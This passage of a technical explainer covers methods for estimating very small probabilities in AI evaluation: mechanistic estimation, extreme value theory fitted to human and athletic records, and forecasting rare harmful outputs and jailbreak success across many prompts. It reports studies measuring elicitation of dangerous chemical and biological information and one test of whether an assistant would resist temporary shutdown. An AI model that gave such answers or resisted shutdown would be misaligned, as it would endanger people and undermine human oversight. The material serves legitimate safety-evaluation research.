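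Wu and colleagues also tested rare events by estimating how often a unit in the last layer would exceed 3. Using the same amount of computation as drawing 5,695 samples, the method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, or 19 bits. Plain sampling would need about six million samples to match that accuracy. The method outperformed the alternatives they tried down to probabilities nearly 100 times lower.

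These results don't yet extend to trained networks. Training adjusts the weights together to produce particular behaviour, so an estimator can't treat them as independent random numbers. *Competing with sampling* reports only partial progress on a network with one trained layer. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods, but only for random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

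### Estimates without a guarantee

The main objection is that a presumption of independence may be false, and the estimate doesn't come with a bound on the resulting error. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, concedes that such an estimator "could have terrible performance". Its example is the share of numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. A mechanistic estimator might presume that the share is half and that the result for one number gives no information about the others. Checking a million numbers then moves the estimate by less than 0.05 percentage points, because they are a small part of the total. If the true share were 60%, a million random samples would make this obvious, but the estimator would still report about 50%.

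ARC replies that a failure this large must have a cause. If the presumption is wrong, there should be an argument explaining why, and researchers can add that argument to the estimator. This is reasonable when samples can reveal the error, since researchers who see a surprising count will know to look for a cause. But if the estimate is one in a trillion and the true probability is a thousand times higher, a million samples will still almost certainly contain no successes, and nothing will prompt researchers to look for the missing argument.

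ARC therefore wants to follow a network's training and record each piece of structure as it forms, without waiting for a surprise. This would also help with networks whose finished weights hide how they work. Most cryptographers believe programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that, when two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can feasibly tell which one a scrambled version came from. But ARC acknowledges in the same post that it doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type.

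Existing guarantees for random networks cover the average error over many draws of the weights, not the error for one particular network. ARC hopes to prove something similar for trained networks, averaging over the randomness in training. Even with such a guarantee, the error could be large for the one model a developer intends to release.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's executive director describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding explanations for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, which the director thinks is less likely than not. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

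## Extrapolating from the observed tail with extreme value theory

None of the methods described so far work when people are the baseline, because nobody can calculate the probability of a person's answer, restart a person from a saved state or record the equivalent of a model's activations. An evaluator usually has only a list of scores, perhaps from a few thousand people, and no score on it matches the AI's achievement. But if the scores measure how well each person did, rather than just pass or fail, the evaluator can fit a curve to the best scores and extend it to the AI's achievement. Hydrologists do this when they estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from less than a century of records.

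Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) point out in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that regions without data provide no information, so any statistical guarantee about them needs extra assumptions. Extreme value theory provides fairly mild ones, based on two limit theorems.

### The two limit theorems

The central limit theorem explains why averages of many independent draws tend towards a normal distribution, almost whatever distribution the draws come from. There is a similar theorem for maxima. Take the largest of n independent draws, and shift and rescale it suitably as n grows. If its distribution settles down to a limit that isn't a single point, that limit must have the form

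Pr(rescaled maximum ≤ x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

where ξ is the tail shape.

The other theorem concerns excesses, the amounts by which draws pass a high threshold u. Under the same condition, the distribution of the excesses approaches a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises, with the same ξ:

Pr(excess > y, given that the draw passes u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ has the same units as the score. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail, and every further 0.69σ adds one bit. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and each additional bit requires a larger increase in score than the one before. When ξ is negative, the curve reaches zero at y = −σ/ξ, and any higher score is impossible under the model. *Statistics of Extremes in Athletics* (Henriques-Rodrigues, Gomes and Pestana, 2011) notes that when ξ is exactly zero, the true distribution may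 or may not have an upper limit.

Most well-known distributions satisfy the condition. But the theorems describe what happens in the limit and don't specify how high an evaluator has to set the threshold.

### Fitting and extending the curve

Suppose 10,000 people take a test, and an AI then scores far above all of them. The evaluator estimates the tail probability as follows:

1. Choose a threshold. Here one person in 100 passes it, which gives 100 excesses.
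2. Estimate σ and ξ from the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed excesses most probable. If ξ is zero, the estimate of σ is just the average excess. Suppose σ is 5 points.
3. Extend the curve to the AI's score, and multiply by the share of people who passed the threshold.

The estimate is therefore

p ≈ 0.01 × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

If the AI scores 100 points above the threshold, it is 20 scale units above it. The table shows the number of bits at this and shorter distances for three values of ξ.

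| Distance above the threshold | ξ = 0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 scale units | 10.4 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| 6 scale units | 13.4 | 15.3 | 16.9 |
| 10 scale units | 16.6 | 21.1 | 26.6 |
| 20 scale units | 22.5 | 35.5 | infinite |

At 20 units, the conclusion depends heavily on ξ. If the 10,000 people are typical of everyone alive, about 1,350 living people could match the AI when ξ is 0.1. Probably no living person could when ξ is zero, and nobody ever will when ξ is −0.05.

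The data can't show which is right. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the standard error of ξ as approximately (1 + ξ)/√n for n excesses. With 100 excesses, an estimate of zero has a standard error of about 0.1 and a 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.2, so the achievement could be worth anything from 18 bits to infinitely many. With a million test takers and 10,000 excesses, the interval for the achievement would still run from 31 to 43 bits, even if σ were known exactly.

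Short extrapolations are much safer. At three scale units the columns differ by less than one bit, but the evaluator doesn't need a fitted curve there, because a sample of 10,000 people can resolve up to 13.3 bits. At six units, just beyond that resolution, the columns already differ by 3.5 bits.

### Curves that agree in the middle

Fitting a familiar curve to all the scores is simpler but can give badly wrong answers. A logistic curve is bell-shaped like the normal curve and looks much the same in the middle. If both have the same mean and standard deviation, 2.3% of people score more than two standard deviations above the mean under the normal curve and 2.6% under the logistic. A few hundred scores would be too few to tell the two curves apart there.

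For a result 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, the normal curve gives about 33 bits, or one person in 6.7 billion. The logistic curve gives 16.5 bits, or one in 92,000, which would mean about 87,000 living people could do as well. Most scores are in the middle, so the middle scores largely determine the fit, but the answer depends on the tail.

Fitting only the highest scores avoids this problem but creates another, because the threshold may be too low for the theorem to apply. Suppose the baseline is exactly normal and the evaluator has enough data to make sampling error negligible. A result six standard deviations above the mean is then worth 29.9 bits. With the threshold set at the top 1%, assuming an exponential tail gives an estimate of 22 bits. Choosing σ and ξ to match the mean and variance of the excesses instead gives ξ = −0.09 and an estimate of 46 bits. That fitted curve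 also assigns zero probability to any result more than 6.3 standard deviations above the mean.

The normal and logistic distributions both have a tail shape of zero in the limit. But a normal tail keeps getting steeper, so an exponential curve fitted at any threshold falls too slowly beyond it. The theorem guarantees that the absolute error in the probability shrinks as the threshold rises, but an estimate of a tiny probability can still be off by a large factor.

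Raising the threshold reduces this bias but leaves fewer excesses to fit. Setting it at the top one in 10,000 improves the exponential estimate from 22 bits to 27, but leaves only a hundredth as many excesses. Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues choose the threshold at which several estimators of ξ agree most closely. This rule is sensible, though they don't claim it is optimal, and the estimators could agree on a wrong value because they all rely on the same theorem.

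### Units, caps and rounding

The number of bits beyond baseline depends only on how outcomes rank, but the fitted curve also depends on the scale used to score them. Taking the logarithm of a heavy-tailed score can give an exponential tail without changing the ranking. An evaluator therefore has to choose a scale on which the tail follows the formula at the available thresholds. For running events, Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues use speeds instead of times.

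Rounding is a problem when σ is small. If scores are whole numbers and σ is about one point, nearly all the excesses take one of a few values, but the formula assumes they vary continuously. A pass/fail score is the extreme case and leaves no tail to fit. Caps are worse because they give the best performers the same score. If several people reach a test's maximum of 100, their results don't show how much higher they could have scored.

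### Apparent findings that did not survive

Zhou tested whether tail shape could distinguish language models that were otherwise similar. Four open models, with 3 billion to 12 billion parameters, each answered 30,000 prompts, and a classifier scored the toxicity of every answer from 0 to 1. Before these runs, Zhou fixed five checks for comparing two models:

- Their average scores had to be nearly equal.
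- The averages for their most toxic tenth of answers had to be nearly equal.
- Each model needed at least 500 answers above the threshold.
- The excesses had to fit the generalized Pareto formula acceptably.
- The estimate of ξ had to stay almost the same when the threshold moved slightly.

A pair that passed these checks would count as different only if the 95% intervals for ξ did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.1.

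Three apparent findings did not hold up. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding random noise to one model's input representations seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. The formula seemed to fit the data well, but only 100 answers in each condition passed the threshold. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

The cap on the toxicity score caused the next false finding. With the threshold at the top 5%, all four models appeared to have very heavy tails, with ξ between 0.9 and 1.2. At the top 1%, the estimate for one model dropped to −1.01, because many of its toxic answers had scores just below 1. Zhou then converted each score s to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. With the converted scores, the estimates at the top 1% lay between −0.18 and zero, and the formula fitted all four models.

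After this conversion, one pair of models still seemed to differ by 0.14 when the threshold was at the top 3%, but the difference did not pass the test at any of the four other thresholds. An evaluator who tried only the top 3%, or who tried all five thresholds and reported only the best result, would have published this difference.

None of the six pairs passed. This is weak evidence that the models' tails have the same shape, because only one pair was similar enough in other respects to compare. That pair's estimates differed by 0.095, just below the required 0.1. The final comparison also used only the top 1% of answers, or about 300 per model, which is fewer than the 500 that Zhou's own check requires.

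Measuring one tail is easier than comparing two, but extrapolating requires a more precise estimate of ξ than Zhou's test did. That test could barely detect a difference of 0.1 in ξ. In the example with 20 scale units, the same difference changes the estimate by 13 bits, between 22.5 and 35.5.

### When the far tail has a different cause

Extrapolation assumes that the same process produces the scores just above the threshold and the much higher ones. Suppose one person in 100,000 knows a trick that always matches the AI's score, and everyone else follows the exponential curve. The true figure is then at most 16.6 bits. But a sample of 10,000 people has a 90% chance of including nobody who knows the trick, in which case the evaluator will estimate 35.5 bits, however well the curve fits the sampled scores.

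Zhou's data visibly mixed different kinds of text. When Zhou scored the same answers by their improbability under each of the four models, the formula didn't fit any of the four sets of scores. The highest-scoring examples included website code and boilerplate text, which have little in common with ordinary prose.

A new tool can also change the tail. In 2006, the econometricians John Einmahl and Jan Magnus estimated the best possible results in 14 athletic disciplines. A Tilburg University press release reported that men could improve the marathon record, then 2:04:55, by no more than 49 seconds. Delayed Gratification's *A matter of time* reports that Sabastian Sawe won the London Marathon on 26 April 2026 in 1:59:30. That is more than four and a half minutes faster than the estimated limit.

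Einmahl and Magnus stated in *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (2006) that their limits applied only to the knowledge, shoes, equipment and drug laws of the time. Nike released a much faster type of running shoe in 2017. *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (2021) analysed times up to 2019 and found that the new shoes had an effect. It estimated that the probability of an official sub-two-hour marathon would exceed 10% only by 2025. An estimate for people working without AI tools can likewise go out of date once people have those tools.

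Estimated limits can also change with the method and data. Tilburg University's press release gave 9.29 seconds as the best possible time for the men's 100 metres. Einmahl and He (2025) estimated 9.56 seconds in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, using several race times from each athlete and letting the distribution differ between athletes. A time of 9.50 seconds would be possible under the older estimate, but under the newer one it would have probability zero and so lie infinitely many bits into the tail.

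Cheating can also produce an extreme result, and extrapolation is a poor way to detect it. In October 2024, the Kenyan runner Ruth Chepngetich won the Chicago Marathon in 2:09:56, breaking the women's world record by nearly two minutes. *Is Ruth Chepngetich’s Marathon World Record Valid?* (Mabe and Smith, 2025) fitted extreme value models to the fastest women's times from earlier Chicago races to see how surprising her time was.

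Mabe and Smith estimated ξ to be between −0.5 and −0.6 in most models, and a negative ξ implies a best possible time. Without any trend, that time was about 2:13. With steady improvement since 1998, it was 2:12:33 for the 2024 race, still slower than Chepngetich ran. When the model allowed improvement to speed up after 2016, just before the new shoes arrived, it fell to 2:07:15. Mabe and Smith then accounted for uncertainty in these estimates and varied the starting year, the number of runners per race and other choices. The probability that the winner would run under 2:10 ranged from 0.4% to 39%, or 8 to 1.4 bits.

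The result also depended on what they treated as given. In their main model with steady improvement, the probability of a winning time under 2:10 was 1.1%. If they assumed that somebody would break the world record, the probability that the new record would be under 2:10 was 35%. People examine a performance for cheating because it broke a record, so the 35% figure is arguably fairer.

Mabe and Smith found no reason to suspect drug use from the performance alone. Chepngetich received a three-year ban in October 2025 after admitting violations involving a banned diuretic found in a sample from March 2025, according to the Athletics Integrity Unit's *Howman* (2025). The BBC's *Marathon record holder Chepngetich given three-year ban* reports that the Chicago record still stands because it predates that sample. Neither the ban nor the tail probability shows whether she broke the rules in Chicago.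 If some earlier runners had used drugs, their results would be in the baseline and would make a drug-assisted record look less surprising than it should.

### Who takes the test

Even a perfect fit describes only the people who took the test. Suppose 1,000 people from a country of ten million enter a mathematics contest, and the fitted curve implies that one entrant in a million would match an AI's score, which is 20 bits relative to the entrants. If the entrants are typical of the country, the figure for the whole country is also 20 bits. If everybody with any chance of matching the AI entered, the figure is 13.3 bits higher, because only one person in 10,000 entered. If the best mathematicians did not enter, the figure could be well below 20 bits.

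Athletics has an advantage here because published rankings are meant to include everyone above a certain standard, so no random sample is needed. Einmahl and Magnus used the personal bests of 1,546 male marathon runners, counting each runner once. But a personal best is the best of many races, so their results describe what an athlete can achieve over a career, and the probability of doing as well in a single race is lower.

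There is no such list for general mental abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) grades questions on scales from 0 to 5 and beyond. As a rule of thumb, a question is at level l if 95% of random groups of 10ˡ people would include someone who answers it correctly. By the rule of three, level 5 corresponds to a success rate of about three in 100,000, or 15 bits. The levels are assigned from written descriptions of what a question demands, so grading a question doesn't require testing 100,000 people.

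Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to tie these levels to real test results. They define a level as −log_B p, where p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly. This is the same measure as bits beyond baseline, with base B instead of base 2. They start from the success rate among test takers, such as the pupils in an international school survey. They then give a language model descriptions of the test takers and the world population, and it estimates the worldwide success rate by adjusting for differences such as age, schooling and language.

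Romero and colleagues checked the method by predicting the success rate of a whole group of test takers from that of a subgroup, and the best versions had low errors. But everyone in both groups had taken the tests, so the check can't show whether the language model is right about people whom such tests never reach. It also provides little evidence about questions that only one person in 100,000 could answer, because a sample of ordinary size would contain few or no successes to compare with the prediction.

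### When a known bound helps

Knowing that a score has a maximum can improve an extrapolation, because a distribution with a maximum can't have a positive ξ in the limit. *Web Scale on a Budget* (Meivar and Avidan, 2026) used this fact to predict how well an image search system would search 100 million images by testing it on a random five million. Such a system ranks images by their similarity to a query. As the collection grows, more unrelated images score above the correct match. The probability that one random image does so is a tail probability, with the match's score as the achievement.

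For each query, they fitted the generalized Pareto formula to the 200 or so highest similarity scores among the unrelated images. The fit gave a positive ξ for 10% to 30% of queries. Because similarity can't exceed 1, they set ξ to zero in those cases and estimated σ again. They then extended the curve to the match's score, unless at least five unrelated images scored higher than the match, in which case they used the count of those images.

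With all 100 million images, five systems had accuracies between 0.15 and 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictions were off by 0.005 on average. Counting alone, which treats anything that never happened in the sample as impossible, overestimated accuracy by 0.057.

The extrapolation was short, because 100 million is only 20 times five million, a difference of 4.3 bits. It also worked much better on average than in individual cases. For matches whose tail probability was below the sampling resolution, the correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and true probabilities was only about 0.4. For 20% to 31% of queries, the fitted curve ended below the match's own score, which gives the match a probability of zero and therefore infinitely many bits. These errors largely cancelled over about 6,000 matches, but an evaluator with a single AI achievement could not average them out.

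A bounded score can still have a tail that looks heavy at the chosen threshold. Zhou's toxicity scores could not exceed 1 either, but their tails looked very heavy when the threshold was at the top 5%. Most of the scores above that threshold were still far below 1, where the cap has little effect on the shape of the curve. Setting ξ to zero there would have made the extrapolated tail fall much too fast, overstating the bits.

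The maximum possible score may also be far above anything the baseline can produce. In another of Meivar and Avidan's tests, on landmark photographs, forcing the fitted curve to end at the maximum similarity of 1 gave an average error of 0.012, compared with 0.008 when they only ruled out a positive ξ. In their main test, the fitted curves typically ended between 0.75 and 0.89.

In the example with 20 scale units, if the threshold is high enough, knowing that the score has some maximum rules out the estimate of 22.5 bits but allows any estimate of 35.5 bits or more. If the evaluator also knows the maximum, the curve must end there, which determines ξ once σ is known. A maximum 30 scale units above the threshold gives 54 bits. One 200 units above gives 37 bits, close to the 35.5 bits at ξ = 0, where the curve has no maximum.

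Outside knowledge helps most when it determines the shape of the tail as well as its endpoint. Suppose the baseline chooses ten settings of a machine at random, and the score is how close the machine's error comes to a known minimum. Near the best settings, the error typically grows with the square of the distance from them. The chance of choosing settings within a distance r is proportional to r¹⁰, so the chance of an error within e of the minimum is proportional to e⁵, and ξ is −0.2. If one random choice in 1,000 comes within 4 units of the minimum, and the e⁵ rule already holds for errors that large, coming within 1 unit is 4⁵, or 1,024, times less likely. Its probability is therefore about one in a million, or 20 bits, which the evaluator can calculate without estimating ξ from data. Nobody has a comparable argument for how mathematical ability is distributed among people.

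## Forecasting from repeated trials on many prompts or tasks

An evaluator can turn pass/fail scores into a distribution with a tail to fit by repeating each trial. The repeats estimate each prompt's elicitation probability q, the chance that a response to it shows the behavior being tested. Suppose a model gets 1,000 harmful requests once each and refuses them all. One request might still have a q of one in 50, and the rest might be far below one in a million. Repeated sampling would reveal the difference, and the evaluator could then extrapolate to the prompts with higher q that a larger number of users would send.

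Repeats show how q varies between prompts, but they don't improve the estimate of its average, the overall probability p. For a fixed number of samples, that estimate is most accurate with one answer to each of many fresh prompts.

### The Gumbel-tail method

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this variation to predict how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a deployment much larger than the evaluation. Let Q(n) be the level of q that one prompt in n reaches. A test with 1,000 prompts gives a fair estimate of Q(100) but can't measure Q(100,000) directly.

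Their Gumbel-tail method takes its name from the limiting distribution for maxima when the tail shape is zero. It first converts each q to a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −ln(−ln q)

A higher q gives a higher ψ, and ψ has no upper limit, so there is no cap to distort the tail. The method assumes that ψ has an exponential tail, which means that for high scores

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

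where a is negative. To find a and b, the evaluator takes the ten highest scores among the m prompts tested and fits a straight line to the logarithm of each one's rank divided by m. The third highest of 1,000 scores, for example, goes with ln(3/1,000).

One prompt in n scores above ψ(n), so −ln n = aψ(n) + b, and therefore

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print this solution with a minus sign in front of b, which doesn't follow from their previous line. Converting the score back to a probability gives

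−ln Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

The left side is proportional to the number of bits, −log₂ Q(n), so each tenfold increase in n multiplies the worst prompt's bits by the same factor, which is less than 1.

Suppose the line gives 20 bits for the worst prompt in 100 and 15 bits for the worst in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in prompts then multiplies the bits by 3/4, so the forecast is 11.3 bits for 10,000 prompts and 8.4 bits for 100,000. The worst prompt's q would rise from one in a million among 100 prompts to about one in 350 among 100,000. With the misprinted sign, the formula would give a q of 98% for the worst of 100 prompts instead of one in a million.

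The case for an exponential tail is partly an analogy with training. When developers train a language model for longer, the logarithm of its average error tends to fall linearly with the logarithm of the computation used. Jones and colleagues suggest that drawing more prompts and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. The analogy is a reason to try the formula, but the formula still has to be tested.

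Ten scores are also too few to estimate the slope precisely. Even if the tail is exactly exponential, the estimated slope will have a relative error of about a third. In the example, an error of that size in either direction changes the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 8.4 bits to about 7 or 10.

### Tests with up to 90,000 prompts

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts asking for information about it. The researchers removed prompts that already contained the key word of the answer, then measured q for two Claude models and their base models.

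In most of these tests, q was the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. The model's likelihoods give this probability directly, without sampling, even when it is extremely small. But it understates the chance of a harmful answer, because a differently worded sentence could do the same harm.

The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They compared the method, which fits a line to the top ten ψ scores, with a log-normal fit, which fits a normal curve to all the scores. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude. The middle row uses the probability of the key word alone, and the last row covers forecasts from 1,000 prompts for deployments of up to 500,000.

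| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest q among the deployment's prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with q above a set level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is 5.6 bits. The errors varied widely. For the highest q, 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or nearly 12 bits. Forecasts from larger evaluations were more accurate. With 1,000 prompts, the average error was between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude for every deployment size.

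The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest q 34% of the time, and the log-normal fit did so 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would underestimate it half the time. But a forecast equal to the exact Q(n) would be too low 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds a level that one in n reaches. The Gumbel-tail method therefore leans clearly towards overestimating the danger, which is the safer direction. Jones and colleagues found that this tendency grew with the length of the forecast.

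They also ran a smaller test in which they measured q by sampling. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 prompts 100 times, or 500 times where harmful answers were scarce, and an answer counted as harmful if it contained the key word. Forecasts of the highest q were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 when assuming that the deployment's worst prompt would be no worse than the evaluation's. This was an easier problem, though, because the largest deployment was 10,000 prompts and they could barely detect a q below 1% with 100 answers per prompt.

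In another test, the prompts were 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an AI assistant, and q was the probability of choosing the misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. Some questions asked whether the assistant would resist a temporary shutdown. Forecasts of the highest q were off by an average of 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. On questions where no instructions in the evaluation had pushed q above one half, the average errors were 0.19 and 0.28, respectively. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it would do as an agent.

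### Forecasts for reworded requests

Angell and colleagues replace the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimate of q, which counts any answer that a judge marks as harmful. They had 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, 7,725 prompts in all. They used a random 30% to predict how likely the other 70% were to include a prompt with q above a given level. If F is the share of evaluation prompts at or below that level, the predicted chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is

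1 − Fⁿ

For example, if 1% of the evaluation prompts exceed the level, 100 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The predictions agreed well with the results on the held-out prompts.

Unlike the Gumbel-tail method, this formula doesn't extrapolate beyond the observed data. If no evaluation prompt exceeds the level, F is 1 and the predicted chance is zero for any n. The random split also made the test easier, because each request had 25 paraphrases and practically every request had some in both parts. The result shows that the estimates carry over to new wordings of the same requests, but not whether they carry over to requests on new subjects. Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by fitting the Gumbel line to importance-sampling estimates.

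### Why a benchmark's failures fall slowly

For capabilities, the evaluator wants to know how many tasks in a set a model would solve with k attempts at each. The benchmark's pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over all its tasks.

On a single task with success probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. At p = 0.1, every 22 further attempts reduce it about tenfold. Yet on many benchmarks, the failure rate averaged across tasks falls as a power law, k^(−b), so each doubling of k reduces it by the same modest factor. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found both patterns in the same data, from 128 mathematics problems and 159 jailbreak prompts.

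Their explanation is that the tasks differ in difficulty. After k attempts, the model has probably solved most tasks with p well above 1/k and few of those with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k. If the density of tasks near p = 0 is C·p^(b−1), the average failure rate for large k is close to

C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant once b is fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies this density near zero.

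The simplest case is a benchmark whose tasks have per-attempt success probabilities p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then exactly 1/(k + 1), so about 1% of the tasks are still unsolved after 100 attempts. If every task had p = 1/2 instead, the average success rate on a first attempt would be the same, but the failure rate after 100 attempts would be about 10⁻³⁰.

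In the jailbreak data, the average failure rate for one model, Llama 3 8B, fell faster than a power law, because every prompt succeeded within the sampling budget and there was no group of extremely resistant prompts to slow the decline.

The exponent b shows how far the tasks reach into the model's tail. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) measured an exponent of 0.34 for a small Llama model on 164 programming problems. At that rate, halving the number of unsolved problems takes about 7.7 times as many attempts. If the power law continued indefinitely, the share of problems more than a given number of bits into the model's tail would halve with about every three further bits.

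They measured the exponent by running the model in rounds, with one attempt at each unsolved problem per round. For each round, they divided the number of problems unsolved at the start by the number the model solved in that round. Under a power law with exponent b, this ratio rises linearly with the round number, with slope 1/b. The result matched the exponent from the ordinary pass@k curve, although the fit used only the first 15 rounds.

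However, more attempts can lower the success rate if an imperfect scoring model picks the final answer, as Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*.

### Beta-binomial forecasts

The usual way to forecast pass@k is to plot it for small k on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line, and extend the line to larger k. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) lists several faults in this method. The points all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much noisier than others. The straight line assumes a power law, which may appear only at values of k larger than any in the data. Some of the extended lines predicted success rates above 100%.

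Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a curve to the spread of difficulty. They assume that each task's p comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Given p, the number of successes in a fixed number of attempts is binomial. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, then calculate the expected failure rate after k attempts,

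B(α, β + k)/B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. For α = 1 and β = 9, this simplifies to 9/(9 + k). The average success rate on a first attempt is 10%, and 0.9% of tasks remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. If every task had p = 0.1, practically none would.

The method also allows different numbers of attempts at different tasks, which is useful because the hardest tasks determine pass@k for large k. Kazdan and colleagues therefore give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts.

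They tested the method on mathematics, programming and jailbreak data with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. Using an average of 1 to 100 attempts per problem, they forecast the success rate for 10 to 1,000 attempts. Their forecasts were closer to the recorded rates than the older methods' forecasts. Except in simulations, they couldn't separate the benefit of concentrating on hard problems from the benefit of the new curve. The 10,000 attempts per problem were also too few to check the curve at probabilities below about one in 10,000.

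A fitted curve gives an estimate for a single task that the model has never solved. After n failures, the expected chance of success on the next attempt is α/(α + β + n). If α = 1 and β = 9, the chance after 990 failures is one in 1,000, or 10 bits, while the rule of three gives a lower bound of 8.4 bits. The estimate depends on the task being typical of the benchmark, which is doubtful if an evaluator picked it because a newer AI had just become the first to solve it.

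### What more tasks cannot settle

One attempt at each task can't show how the chance of success varies between tasks, however many tasks there are. If 1% of the attempts succeed, pass@100 could be anywhere from 1% to 63%. It is 1% if the model always solves 1% of the tasks and never solves the others, and 63% if every task has p = 1%.

A second attempt at each task would distinguish these two cases, because in only one of them would the AI nearly always repeat its successes. But two attempts would still not distinguish some other pairs of cases. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per task reveal only the averages across tasks of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ, where p is the chance of solving a task in one attempt. Pass@k depends on the averages up to pᵏ, so n attempts per task determine it for k up to n, but generally leave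 a range of possible values for larger k.

The proof uses pairs of benchmarks that give the same results over a few attempts but diverge over many. In one such pair, the first benchmark has tasks whose success probabilities p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second, half the tasks have p = 0.211 and half have p = 0.789. With three attempts at each task, zero, one, two and three successes each have a 25% chance in both benchmarks. After 100 attempts, the expected share of tasks still unsolved is about 1% in the first and one in 41 billion in the second.

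To see how much this matters, Singh and Singh used public data with 10,000 attempts per task for Llama 3 models. They calculated every failure rate after 1,000 attempts that would be consistent with the results of 16 or 64 attempts per task, assuming enough tasks to remove all sampling noise.

| Benchmark and model | Failure rate from the full data | Possible range, 16 attempts | Possible range, 64 attempts |
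|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B model | 6.7% | 0.09% to 17% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, 70B model | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, 70B model | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, 70B model | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

With 16 attempts, the failure rate on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was uncertain by a factor of 183 for the smaller model and over 2,600 for the larger. Little of that uncertainty remained after 64 attempts. A real benchmark of about 100 tasks also has sampling noise, so the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

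Forecasters who assume a beta curve get a single number because the curve supplies the missing averages. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the curve predicted that on average 0.001% of tasks would remain unsolved after 1,000 tries each, which is at least 85 times too low. Nearly all the remaining failures came from one task, which the model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts. It solved every other task more than 20% of the time, and a smooth curve fitted mostly to those tasks didn't allow for such an outlier. On the other three benchmarks, the beta forecast was 4.5% to 29% above even the top of the plausible range.

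Accurate predictions of held-out attempts, as in Kazdan and colleagues' tests, are therefore good evidence for a curve over the range they tested. They are much weaker evidence about tasks with a one-in-a-billion chance of success, which would have looked the same as impossible tasks in all of these data.

### Averaging bits across tasks

Suppose an older model has a success probability of 1/2 on one task and 2⁻⁴⁰ on another. The average probability is almost exactly 1/4, which is 2 bits. Taken separately, the tasks are 1 bit and 40 bits, so the average number of bits is 20.5. The easiest task mostly determines the average probability, while the hardest mostly determines the average number of bits.

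The 2-bit average is right for one attempt at a task picked at random. But if a new model solves both tasks, the older model's chance of also solving both, with one independent attempt at each, is 2⁻⁴¹, which is 41 bits in total, or an average of 20.5 per task.

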